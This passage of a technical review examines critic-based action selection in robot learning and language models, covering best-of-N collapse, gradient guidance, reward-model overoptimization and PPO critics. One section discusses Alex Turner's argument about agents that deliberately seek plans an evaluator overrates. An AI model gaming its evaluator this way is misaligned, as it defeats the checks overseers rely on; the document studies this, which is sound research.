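| AntMaze-Large | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| HumanoidMaze-Medium | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| AntSoccer-Arena | 15% | 78% | 93% |
| Cube-Double | 6% | 67% | 79% |
| Scene-Play | 31% | 64% | 71% |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 1% | 28% | 84% |

The frozen policy did better in all six environments, but Puzzle-4x4 and HumanoidMaze account for about 70% of the total gain. A second critic, based on transitive reinforcement learning, produced a smaller improvement, from about 51% to 57%. The third critic, which had no jointly trained counterpart, used plain Q-learning with no special protection against unseen actions and still averaged a little over 60%.

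Lin and colleagues emphasize that plain Q-learning reached 87% on Puzzle-4x4, compared with 28% for the jointly trained IQL policy. They suggest that IQL's expectile gives too little weight to rare successes, as in the example with one good action in a hundred. But the IQL critic reached 84% on the same environment when it was used to choose among the frozen policy's candidates, so inaccuracy in its value estimates is unlikely to have been the main problem.

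The headline figure somewhat overstates the frozen policy's performance. For the IQL and transitive critics, the researchers chose the best of six values of N for each task, using average success rates from the same five training runs that produced the figure. Taking the best of six noisy measurements overstates performance for the same reason that a top-scored candidate is overrated. In four of the 30 tasks, the best N for the IQL critic was 1, so the critic had only one candidate and made no choice.

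Results with the same N for every task suggest that tuning N for each task inflates the scores only modestly. The best single N gave 77% on Cube-Double and 78% on Puzzle-4x4, compared with 79% and 84% when N was tuned for each task. Some of that difference is probably a real benefit of tuning, but an engineer can tune N this way only by running the robot, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

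The full results for different numbers of candidates, all with IQL critics, are more informative than the averages:

| N | Cube-Double, frozen policy | Puzzle-4x4, frozen policy | Puzzle-4x4, jointly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| 8 | 69% | 76% | 65% |
| 16 | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| 32 | 62% | 76% | 66% |

On Cube-Double, where a robot arm moves two cubes, picking randomly among 32 candidates succeeded only 7% of the time, so the improvement came from the critic's ranking, not from sampling more actions.

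### Why a second candidate can change so much

The success rate can rise from 5% to 69% with only two candidates because the robot chooses again at every step, and small improvements multiply. A single choice between two candidates could at most double the success rate.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each proposed action has a 3% chance of ruining the attempt. With one candidate per step, the robot succeeds with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. Now give it two independent candidates and a critic that picks the harmless one 95% of the time when only one is harmful. A step goes wrong if both candidates are harmful, or if one is and the critic picks it:

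0.03² + 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0038

The chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake is then 0.9962^100, or about 68%. A critic that chooses at random leaves the success rate at 5%, much as the random pick did on Cube-Double. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes are often recoverable and rarely independent. But they show that a moderately good critic can greatly raise the success rate of a policy whose individual actions are already mostly fine.

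Rare errors also do more damage when the robot makes many choices per attempt. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 would make the attempt fail and is so overrated that the critic always picks it. Over 100 steps, the robot samples 200 candidates if N is 2, and about 2% of attempts fail for this reason. If N is 32, it samples 3,200 candidates, and about 27% fail. A flaw too rare to show up in an ordinary accuracy test could therefore produce a decline like the one on Cube-Double between 4 and 32 candidates.

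Even a perfect critic can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If the only useful action has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, two candidates include it about 2% of the time and 32 candidates about 28% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, no practical number of candidates is likely to include it. Lin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach, since an imitation policy reproduces the gaps in the recordings it learned from.

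The ceiling applies to individual actions, though, not to whole sequences. On Puzzle-4x4, the frozen policy never succeeded in the runs with one candidate but succeeded 32% of the time with two. The policy could already propose every action it needed, and the critic helped it choose enough of them to solve the puzzle.

### Should the policy learn from the critic as well?

Lin and colleagues give two reasons to keep the critic out of the policy's training. First, they argue that a policy trained to maximise an inaccurate critic's estimates drifts towards actions the critic overrates, where its estimates are even less accurate, and that offline learning collects no new experience to interrupt this loop. Second, they argue that the usual remedies, such as penalising unfamiliar actions, force a compromise between staying close to the data and choosing good actions.

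Some evidence of drift comes from one environment, where 6.8% of the imitation policy's actions fell outside a region meant to contain about 95% of them. The figures were 16.8% and 31.3% for two policies that had learned from critics. The critics also tended to rate actions outside the region more highly. But a policy has to depart from imitation somewhere to improve on it, and choosing among N candidates also changes which actions the robot takes. The region was also drawn in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so it is only a rough measure of how unfamiliar an action is.

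Among policies trained with different penalties on unfamiliar actions, a penalty strength of 2 kept actions closest to the imitation policy, while a strength of 10 gave the highest success rate. The best penalty for safety was therefore not the best for performance, but this does not show that freezing the policy removes the problem. Choosing N, the number of candidates, involves a similar compromise, since a larger N finds better actions but also more actions that the critic overrates. Adjusting N does take much less computation, because no network needs retraining.

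The loop is also a poor explanation for the study's largest gain. An IQL critic learns only from recorded actions, so the policy's drift cannot affect the critic's estimates. Joint training could still push the policy towards the critic's existing errors, but it would not make those errors grow.

Lin and colleagues' test on Puzzle-4x4 suggests a simpler explanation. Letting the jointly trained policy choose among several candidates raised its success from 32% to a peak of 72%, at N = 4, while the frozen policy peaked at 78%, at N = 16. Most of the gain over the original method thus came from choosing at every step, which the jointly trained policy can also do. The frozen policy's remaining advantage of about seven points is smaller than the spread between training runs, and the jointly trained policy was ahead with only two or four candidates.

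The researchers also interpret the jointly trained policy's decline after its peak as a sign of drift. They place that peak at N = 8, but it is at N = 4 in their own figures. But the decline was smaller than the spread between runs at the peak, and the frozen policy lost even more on Cube-Double, falling from 77% to 62%.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) support part of the case in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They found that performance often depends less on the critic's quality than on how well the policy uses the critic (policy extraction) and how well the policy handles new situations. That agrees with the Puzzle-4x4 result, where the same type of critic gave very different success rates depending on how the robot used it.

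But Park and colleagues recommend almost the opposite treatment, gradient-based extraction, which adjusts the policy's weights to raise the critic's score. In Lin and colleagues' study, the policy trained jointly with the transitive critic learned in roughly this way, and freezing gained only about six points over it, compared with 21 for IQL. The two comparisons also use different critics, so this is only weak evidence that choosing among actions adds less when the policy's training is stronger.

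Older results are similarly mixed. In Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' comparison, a diffusion policy trained directly on its critic averaged 88 on walking and running tasks, compared with 82 for IDQL, but 70 in the mazes, where IDQL scored 79. Lin and colleagues also report that contrastive reinforcement learning, a jointly trained method, reached 88% on AntMaze-Large and 69% on HumanoidMaze-Medium, where none of their frozen-policy versions exceeded 49% and 61%, respectively. However, contrastive reinforcement learning failed almost completely on Puzzle-4x4.

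The practical reasons for freezing the policy are stronger than the theoretical ones. The V-GPS critic has 25.6 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as OpenVLA, the largest policy it steered, so training it takes far less computation than retraining the policy. The same policy can serve many tasks with a different critic for each, and the approach works even when a company offers its policy only as an online service. However, generating several candidates at every step slows the robot down. With 50 candidates, Octo-small took about 1.6 times as long to make each decision, but OpenVLA could not process candidates in a batch and had to run once for each.

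## When more candidates find the critic's mistakes

The extra computing time is a minor drawback if the critic reliably picks better actions. In one recent test, however, a good robot policy almost always failed when a critic chose among just four candidates.

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a critic to improve robot policies. The policy that failed was MolmoAct2, a 5.5-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs ten movements at a time. The researchers tested it on LIBERO-Pro, which has four suites of simulated robot-arm tasks. They ran each task in its original form and with four kinds of change, such as moved objects or different surroundings.

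On its own, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 75.0% of attempts. With best-of-4 selection, its average success rate fell to 4.3%, and adding more candidates eliminated most of the remaining successes.

| Suite | Policy alone | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Critic's apparent advantage, N = 4 to N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
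| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

The apparent advantage is the winner's score minus the average score of all the candidates. It would rise with any critic, even a perfect one, because the highest of 16 scores is usually further above the average than the highest of 4. If the scores were Gaussian, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.7 from 4 candidates to 16, and in these four suites it grew by factors of 1.6 to 2.0. Kim and colleagues describe a rising advantage with falling success as the signature of over-optimization, but only the collapse in success is evidence of a problem.

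On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the same method changed the success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, by only +1.4, +1.0, −0.4 and 0.0 percentage points in the four suites. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of three values of N for each suite using the same attempts they report. With 500 attempts per suite, chance alone can easily produce differences of a point or two. A third policy, tested on a different set of tasks, gained 1.6 points.

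The critics' design looks reasonable. Each task had its own critic, a set of ten networks trained by bootstrapping on recorded attempts by the policy. A candidate's score was the average of the networks' estimates minus half their standard deviation, so more variation between the estimates lowered the score.

### Could a few terrible movements explain it?

Kim and colleagues argue that the critics were reliable only for actions that the recorded attempts covered well, and that choosing the highest-scoring candidate favoured rare actions whose values the critics overestimated. They also checked for some obvious programming errors and found that best-of-N used the same critic as the other methods, treated higher scores as better and sampled its candidates independently.

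This explanation can be tested because a single choice among four candidates makes no output more than four times as likely as before. In the unperturbed condition, MolmoAct2 failed 2.8% of the time on its own and 91.8% of the time with best-of-4. Suppose every failure came from one fatal sequence of movements, and a task takes 20 choices. The policy alone would then have a risk of about 0.14% per choice. Best-of-4 could raise that risk to at most 0.57%, for a failure rate of about 11% over 20 choices. A 91.8% failure rate would require a risk of about 12% per choice, some 80 times the original.

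The number of choices barely affects this result. If a failure instead required two bad sequences in the same attempt, selection could make that combination up to 16 times as likely, for a failure rate of at most about 45%. The observed failure rate is possible under this limit only if each failure requires at least three bad sequences.

Rare actions that the critics greatly overrate cannot be the only explanation, because a set of four candidates would seldom include one. The critics also learned from the policy's own attempts, so most candidates should have resembled actions in the training data.

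A more plausible explanation is a small error that the critic repeats in the same direction. Suppose each sequence of movements leaves the gripper off its intended path by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Over 20 sequences these errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about 4.5 mm. Now suppose the critic gives slightly higher scores to sequences that end further to the left. The leftmost of four candidates is on average about 1 mm left of the intended path, so after 20 choices the gripper is about 2 cm off, enough to miss a handle, even though the policy might have produced any of the chosen sequences without the critic.

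A working policy would normally correct the drift. The drift causes failure only if it carries the robot into situations that the policy handles badly, or if the critic keeps picking the candidates that correct least. A critic that gave higher scores to smaller movements could also make the robot run out of time without a single obvious mistake. The LIBERO-10 results fit the idea of accumulating errors fairly well, since its tasks are the longest and success fell to almost nothing even though the critic's apparent advantage was the smallest of the four.

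However, the fault may lie elsewhere. The published comparison lacks a run in which the robot picks one of its four candidates at random. With random selection, success should stay near 75%, and if it didn't, the problem would be in how the program generates or executes candidates. Nakamoto and colleagues included this control in their eggplant test. Picking the *lowest*-scored candidate would also be informative, since a high success rate would mean the ranking was reversed.

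One other result suggests that the MolmoAct2 critics were poor. When Kim and colleagues used them to fine-tune the policy, average success fell from 75% to about 56%, whereas the same procedure helped SmolVLA in three of four suites. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of fine-tuning such a large model in limited time. That may be right, but poor critics would also have lowered success.

### Following the critic's slope

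The same critics did no damage when the researchers used them in Q-Guided Flow (QGF), which generates one action and adjusts it with the critic during generation. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this method.

QGF steers a flow-matching policy while it turns noise into an action. At time t, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), the policy's network outputs a velocity v, the direction in which to move the unfinished action a. QGF then does three things:

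1. It estimates the finished action by taking one large step along the current velocity: â = a + (1 − t)v.
2. It calculates the critic's gradient at â, which is the direction of change that would raise the score fastest.
3. It takes the next small step, of size δ, with a multiple w of that gradient added to the velocity: a ← a + δ[v + w∇Q(s,â)].

MolmoAct2 averaged 76.1% on LIBERO-Pro with QGF and 76.2% with Kim and colleagues' method, Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF). AGF trains a small network in advance to predict how a small change at each step would affect the critic's score for the finished action, so the robot doesn't have to run the critic while it works. On a physical robot arm, AGF raised success from 67% to 84% in 75 attempts, while QGF reached 68%. The researchers did not try best-of-N on the physical arm.

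Kim and colleagues' explanation is that guidance makes local corrections close to what the policy would have done, where the critic has enough data. This could matter if, for example, a robot can grasp a cup from the left or the right, and the critic overrates every grasp from the right by 0.2. Best-of-N compares scores across the two sides, so this error will often make it choose the right. A robot that is already forming a grasp from the left and follows the gradient is unaffected, because adding a constant to the scores on the right doesn't change the slope on the left. Gradient guidance is more vulnerable than best-of-N to a small bump in the critic's estimates that barely changes any score but points the slope the wrong way.

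Tuning may also explain part of the contrast, because guidance has a strength setting, w, that engineers can turn down until even a bad critic has little effect. The researchers chose the best strength for each suite, and for QGF it was the lowest they tried in two of the four suites. Best-of-N had no comparably weak setting, since the smallest number of candidates they tried was four.

"Local" may also be the wrong word for QGF's guidance, since its best strength on the Goal suite was 2, nominally a push twice as large as the policy's own velocity. The policy recalculates its velocity after every push, which could bring it back towards ordinary actions. But a critic that always scored leftward movements higher would push the gripper left under guidance too, so a repeated small error doesn't fully explain why one method collapsed and the other didn't.

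Best-of-N worked well in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments, which used 20 simulated tasks and critics trained on very large sets of recordings, most with 100 million steps. QGF beat best-of-4, while best-of-16 did about as well as QGF or slightly better. Generating four actions with QGF and keeping the highest-scored one matched best-of-16. Increasing the number of candidates from four to 16 therefore still helped in these experiments, whereas choosing among 16 left MolmoAct2 with almost no successes.

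The amount of training data for the critic may explain part of the difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained critics on only a quarter or half of the recordings, QGF did worse on some tasks. When they cut the policy's training data instead, performance hardly changed.

Their study also shows that following a gradient can give poor results. An older variant calculates the gradient at the unfinished, noisy action instead of at the estimated finished one. The critic was not trained on such noisy actions. This variant got the highest critic scores in the comparison, above even best-of-N, but performed poorly. Its finished actions were also the furthest from anything in the recordings, which suggests that it had found places where the critic's estimates were too high.

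This variant can fail even when the scores are accurate. In a one-dimensional example, Zhou and colleagues replaced the learned critic with an exact formula, the negative squared distance to the best action. The variant still missed the best action at every strength they tried, because the direction that improves a half-finished action does not always lead to the best finished one.

### Ranking actions within one situation

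Before using their critics, Kim and colleagues tested them on 1,200 attempts at the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Successful attempts received higher scores than failed ones, and their scores rose as the task progressed. This suggests that the critics can judge situations, but best-of-N requires them to compare candidates for the same situation.

A critic's score for an action is the value of the situation, V, plus the action's advantage. Suppose V ranges from 0.1 just after the robot has dropped the object to 0.9 when it is about to finish, while the four candidates in any one situation differ by only 0.02. A critic with typical errors of 0.05 will separate successful attempts from failed ones almost perfectly, but it will rank the four candidates little better than chance. This is harder to fix with recorded attempts, because a real robot takes only one action in each exact situation, so the critic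 has to estimate the value of the alternatives from similar situations.

The contrastive critics that chose worse than random in Singh's navigation problem show how wide the gap can be between doing well on the training task and choosing well among candidates. Critics of this kind are trained to score the goal that an action actually led to above an unrelated goal, and on eight simulated robot tasks they did so 96% to 100% of the time.

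In theory, contrastive training should produce the right ranking. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the score for action a and goal g is

log [p(g | s,a) / p(g)] + constant

where p(g | s,a) is the probability of reaching g after taking a in situation s, with later arrivals counting for less, and p(g) is how common the goal is overall. When the situation and goal are fixed, only p(g | s,a) varies between actions, so the highest score belongs to the action with the highest value. But a real network can do almost perfectly on its training task without getting this order right. A direct route and a long detour both lead to the goal, and both make it easy to tell from an unrelated one. Nothing in that test penalises a critic for scoring the detour higher.

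Singh then tested the ranking directly in a simulated maze. For each of 688 pairs of a situation and a goal, every critic scored the same 64 candidate actions. In the table, a regret of 0 means the critic picked the best candidate, and 1 means its pick was no better than average.

| Critic | Pairs of candidates in the right order | Regret of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by bootstrapping | about 95% | 0.04 |
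| Contrastive, basic version | about 70% | 0.66 |
| Contrastive, scores limited to a fixed range | about 62% | 1.15 |

The last critic ordered most pairs of actions correctly but still picked actions that were worse than average, because its mistakes were concentrated among its highest scores. A test of how well a critic ranks actions within a situation therefore has to measure the quality of the top-scoring action as well as the accuracy of the overall order.

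The comparison somewhat favours the bootstrapped critic, since the "right order" came from three other networks trained in a similar way. Still, further tests suggest that the training method matters more than the type of network. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, the basic contrastive critic scored 0.41. Using a more flexible network raised this to 0.46, while keeping the original network and switching to bootstrapping raised it to 0.70. Making both changes raised it to 0.90.

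Singh also tested the critics' chosen actions on the simulated robot. For each critic, the simulator restored the same starting state, executed one chosen action and then let the same policy finish the attempt. Compared with a random candidate, the bootstrapped critic's choice raised the average discounted return by 0.012 and the basic contrastive critic's by 0.007. The difference between the two critics is small enough to be chance, so their large gap in ranking made little practical difference to a single choice.

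A critic's poor ranking can be harmless if the policy recovers from a slightly worse action. But an error too small to detect in one choice can still ruin a task if the critic repeats it 20 times, as the drifting gripper shows. Testers can check whether the critic ranks actions correctly by restoring a state and trying each candidate, but they can only find out whether its errors accumulate by running complete attempts in which the critic chooses at every step.

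### The same pattern with external scorers

Language-model researchers encountered this problem earlier with external scorers. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and used it to choose among answers to grade-school math problems. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem, then fell. They suggested that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

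Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the decline systematically in 2023. People could not rate enough answers for the purpose, so a large reward model stood in for the truth, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers with the small models and measured quality with the large one. For best-of-N, the true gain followed a simple curve:

true gain = d(α − βd)

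Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of candidates, the gain falls slowly as N increases past the peak. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, it would return to zero at roughly 5 million.

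Later results are less reassuring. For example, Yu and colleagues measured a near-total loss of accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks. But these declines took hundreds of candidates, while MolmoAct2's performance collapsed with four.

That difference probably has more to do with how often each system chooses than with whether the scorer is the policy's own. A program that ranks 400 complete answers chooses once, while MolmoAct2 chose again after every ten movements, and the limit on how strongly selection can favor particular outputs multiplies with each choice. A small N therefore doesn't necessarily mean that selection puts little pressure on the critic's errors.

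### Agents that aim for a high score

None of the policies in these experiments was trying to fool its critic. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued against building more capable agents whose main goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly.

Suppose designers who want diamonds build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. Every realistic evaluator overrates some plans. An agent that wants a high estimate has no reason to avoid those plans, and if it understands how the evaluator works, it can search for them deliberately. The optimizer's curse is strongest when the agent considers every possible plan. Turner doubts that a smarter evaluator would help, because a smarter agent could tailor its plans to the new evaluator's weaknesses. The problem also seems just as hard for simple goals, such as planting flowers, which suggests to Turner that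 it comes from having an agent seek high estimates, not from the complexity of what people want.

Turner instead proposes an agent that cares about the diamonds themselves. He compares two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first. As they become more capable, the second child learns which irrelevant things raise his mother's ratings and starts pursuing them. The first child also makes plans and judges them, and sometimes judges badly, but he gains nothing by deceiving himself.

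Turner says this argument does not apply to a person who considers a few plans and picks the most promising one, and he expects the mistakes that result to be mostly small. He also does not object to using an evaluator's scores as rewards in training, since an agent trained that way need not end up wanting high scores.

One reply is that the alternative has the same problem. Designers must somehow instil the love of diamonds, and they may get it slightly wrong. An agent with a mistaken idea of what counts as a diamond would fill its warehouses with the wrong stones, and to the designers this would be just as much an exploited error. Turner's defenders answer that such an agent at least tries to protect its own judgement, while the score-seeking agent wants to exploit the evaluator even when its training has gone to plan. Turner's critics respond that if everything had gone to plan, the evaluator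 would have no flaws to exploit.

Much of this disagreement is about how much error each design can tolerate. An evaluator that has to score every possible plan fails if it badly overrates even one that the agent can find. Turner's design has an advantage if roughly correct values are enough for a good outcome, but most of that advantage disappears if small errors in values also lead to disaster once an agent is powerful enough.

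Another critic thinks the argument applies mainly to simple, fixed evaluators that judge plans only by their predicted consequences and face a vast range of strange plans. An evaluator that kept learning as the range of plans grew, and that marked down suspicious-looking plans, would be harder to fool. This critic also points out that any planner needs some way of rating plans, so the danger arises only when the rating itself becomes the goal. Turner largely agreed and clarified that his objection covers agents that mainly or only pursue the evaluator's output.

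Robot experiments can't settle which kind of goal is safer, because none of these policies reasons about its critic. The closest parallel is the gradient variant that reached the highest scores but got poor results. MolmoAct2 is more relevant to Turner's view that choosing among a few ordinary options is tolerable. If its critics were to blame, choosing among four options at a time was enough to ruin nearly every attempt, even though no part of the system was trying to deceive.

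## Reranking a language model's finished answers with its training critic

Choosing among a language model's complete answers requires using its critic only once, whereas a robot's critic is used repeatedly, so its small errors can accumulate. PPO already trains a critic that could be used for this, but when Liu and colleagues used it in 2023 to choose among 50 candidates, the result was no better than taking the first one.

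### What the critic learns during PPO

PPO repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a reward model or checking program scores each finished answer.
2. PPO subtracts a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the starting model.
3. PPO compares the return that followed each token with the critic's prediction, and makes tokens that did better than predicted more likely.
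4. The trainer moves the critic's predictions towards the observed returns.

Without discounting, the return from token t onward is

G_t = R − β × (sum over tokens k from t to the end of log[π(a_k|s_k) / π₀(a_k|s_k)])

Here R is the final score, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The critic therefore predicts the final score minus the penalties still to come. In some recent mathematics runs, including Li and colleagues', β is zero, so the critic predicts the probability that the answer will be correct.

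The critic makes each prediction before the next token appears, so a 20-token text has 20 trained predictions, the last made after 19 tokens. Reranking uses the critic's value for the finished text, but Liu and colleagues point out that PPO never trains this value to match the reward. They still consider it a reasonable substitute, partly because many developers start the critic as a copy of the reward model.

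After training, most developers save or release only the policy, because the critic is no longer needed and takes a lot of memory to keep running. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory needed to train a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 gigabytes.

### Fifty candidates and no improvement

Liu and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, to continue text in a chosen tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Each test prompt had the opposite tone, and the model added at most 20 tokens. The last column gives the perplexity of the positive continuations under another language model. Perplexity is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the writing is more fluent.

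| Method | Positive tone achieved | Negative tone achieved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.44% | 65.28% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, critic chooses | 51.47% | 65.62% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-N, reward model chooses | 72.16% | – | 3.58 |
| Critic chooses one token at a time | 62.47% | – | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.00% | – | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.72% | 91.09% | 3.42 |

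The paper's main best-of-N results use the critic to select answers, although the introduction's description of best-of-N as directly optimising the reward could suggest that the reward model was used. Selection with the reward model appears only in an appendix, where it gained about 20 percentage points.

In a second task, the researchers trained the model to avoid toxic language. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. Averaged across prompts, this score was 0.1880 for the policy alone, 0.1782 when the critic chose each continuation from 20 candidates, and 0.1241 with tree search.

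### Searching with the same critic

The search, which Liu and colleagues call PPO-MCTS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, it builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, up to 50 times in the sentiment task:

1. **Select.** Starting from the text so far, follow the branch with the highest Q(s,a) + c × π(a|s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)) until reaching a text that the search has not yet explored. N counts visits, s′ is the text with token a added, and c is a constant. The second term favours tokens that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried.
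2. **Expand.** Add branches for the policy's most likely next tokens.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the new text with the critic, without writing it out to the end. If the text is already complete, use the real reward, or the critic's value when the reward is unavailable.
4. **Back up.** Return to the start of the tree, updating every branch on the way. Each Q(s,a) becomes the token's own reward, including the drift penalty, plus the discounted average value found beyond it. Each text's average value becomes the visit-weighted average of its branches' Q-values.

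The program then picks a token, favouring those with the most visits, and starts again from the longer text.

Standard tree search starts every untried branch with a Q of zero. This works badly with PPO critics, whose values can be in the tens. If the critic values every sensible continuation at about 20, c is 8, and the search has made 49 visits, an untried token with a probability of 0.1 scores only 0 + 8 × 0.1 × 7 = 5.6. Branches already tried score about 20, so the search would never explore it. Liu and colleagues therefore start each branch's Q at the critic's value for the text it extends. This raises the untried token's score to 25.6, so the search tries it. Without this change, the success rate for positive text fell from 86.72% to 78.75%, and the continuations became much more repetitive.

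Human raters confirmed the improvement in tone, preferring the text produced by search in 49% of comparisons for positive sentiment and the policy's own text in 27%. But they more often judged the policy's own text to be on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive continuations and 50% to 30% for negative ones.

The gains were smaller on two other tasks. When the model wrote background knowledge to help another model answer commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 58.69% to 59.11%. For a chatbot, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75. Using the critic to choose one token at a time instead cut the reward to 0.89.

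The search is also slow. Liu and colleagues' simplest estimate is that 50 rounds of search per token take about 100 times as long as ordinary generation, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. Training with PPO for ten times as many steps achieved nearly the same success rate (86.34%) without search, but the text was less fluent.

Part of the search's advantage may come from choosing tokens less randomly. With one round and one branch per token, the search reached 64.06%, even though there is only one candidate for the critic to score and the program outputs the policy's most likely token.

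### Why did reranking gain so little?

Reranking with the reward model raised success to 72%, so a lack of good candidates can't explain the result. That figure may be close to the limit for reranking with this policy. The paper's description suggests that the reward classifier also judged the final results. If so, choosing by reward failed only when every candidate failed, so about 28% of sets contained no positive continuation. Tree search could exceed this limit because it assembles texts that the policy would rarely write from start to finish.

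A weak critic doesn't fully explain the loss either. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, the gain from best-of-N was proportional to the correlation between score and quality, so a critic with a tenth of the reward model's correlation should have gained roughly two points on positive text. Reranking with the actual critic lost one point, so its scores for finished texts seem to have contained almost no information about which was better.

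Yet the same critic was useful during the search. Some of the difference arises because the search uses the critic repeatedly, so a slight preference for positive words can add up over 20 tokens. Much of the rest could arise because PPO didn't train the critic's final prediction. Reranking depends on that prediction if it scores the completed text, while the search mostly evaluates unfinished texts, which PPO did train the critic to score. A simple test would be to rerank by the prediction one token earlier, or by the average prediction over the whole text.

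The critic may also have learned mainly which prompts were difficult. That would help it predict rewards without helping it compare two continuations of the same prompt. Later work on mathematics found strong evidence of this problem.

### Good predictions, poor rankings

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether a PPO critic could compare alternative steps in a solution. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and estimated each one's true value by averaging the results of 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic for their 7-billion-parameter model identified the best step about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

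Their critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, so their predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in true values. But most of that variation can come from differences between problems. Suppose the average values of different problems have a standard deviation of 0.35, while the values of the steps available within one problem have a standard deviation of 0.05. A critic that always outputs the problem's average explains 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.05²), or 98%, of the variance, even though it ranks the steps within a problem no better than chance.

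Many steps barely affected the chance of solving the problem, so some of the five must have been nearly tied. Near-ties make any ranking test harder, but they don't fully explain the critic's errors. VinePPO, the paper's alternative to a critic, estimates values by averaging the results of fresh continuations (nine by default), and it identified the best step with high accuracy.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's errors grew as a solution progressed. They suspect that the critic had partly memorised early steps, which resemble the training data more closely. Li and colleagues, however, found that rankings improved as more of the text became visible. Both findings can be true because a solution's true value moves towards 0 or 1 as it nears its end, so the critic can make larger errors on finished answers and still put them in the right order.

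Li and colleagues' critic is the more encouraging case for reranking. It was trained on 563,200 solutions labelled as correct or incorrect. It ranked attempts at the same problem with 84% accuracy, but incorrect attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer raised that figure. Among finished attempts, its accuracy was 75%.

To see what 75% could achieve, take a problem that the policy solves half the time, and let the critic choose between two finished attempts. Both are correct a quarter of the time, and exactly one is correct half the time, so the success rate becomes

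0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.62

A perfect scorer would reach 0.75. This is a calculation from the ranking accuracy, not a reranking result. With many candidates, the gain would depend on which answers scored highest.

The critic tends to score shorter answers higher, which could also distort the choice. Li and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how scores changed with length among answers with the same outcome and subtracting that change. They also converted the corrected score to pass or fail, which helped in training but would work poorly for reranking because all passing answers would tie.

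### Repairing the critic

Most work on better critics aims to improve training rather than reranking, but some of it addresses the same weaknesses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines why PPO often fails on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It identifies two faults in the critic and proposes a method called VC-PPO to fix both.

The first fault comes from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which scores complete answers and gives misleading values for unfinished ones. VC-PPO initially keeps the policy fixed while training the critic on the returns of that policy's answers.

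The second fault comes from a setting called λ, which controls how much the critic's training targets rely on its own later predictions. The final reward's weight in a target is multiplied by λ for every token between the prediction and the reward. With λ = 0.95, the weight 200 tokens before the end is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, so the real outcome has almost no effect on how early predictions are trained. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic, which preserves the full reward, and keeps 0.95 for the policy, which benefits more from less noisy estimates.

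*VAPO* (2025) uses both repairs. It outperformed methods without a critic, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces the computing resources needed by replacing one large critic with several small ones. It uses several because a single small critic performed worse than a full-sized one.

Even so, critics often miss changes in the chance of success within a solution. *TPPO* (2026) reports how often a standard critic correctly predicted whether that chance had risen or fallen between two points. Its accuracy fell from 50.34% to 45.91% during training, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

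Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call a related problem value flattening: the critic's predictions stay nearly level while the true chance of success changes sharply. They trace it partly to the critic's loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final outcome R. If v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the answer, then

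average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation between predictions in the same answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because with unlimited data the loss is still lowest when every prediction equals the true expected return. With limited data, though, flat predictions may be easier to learn.

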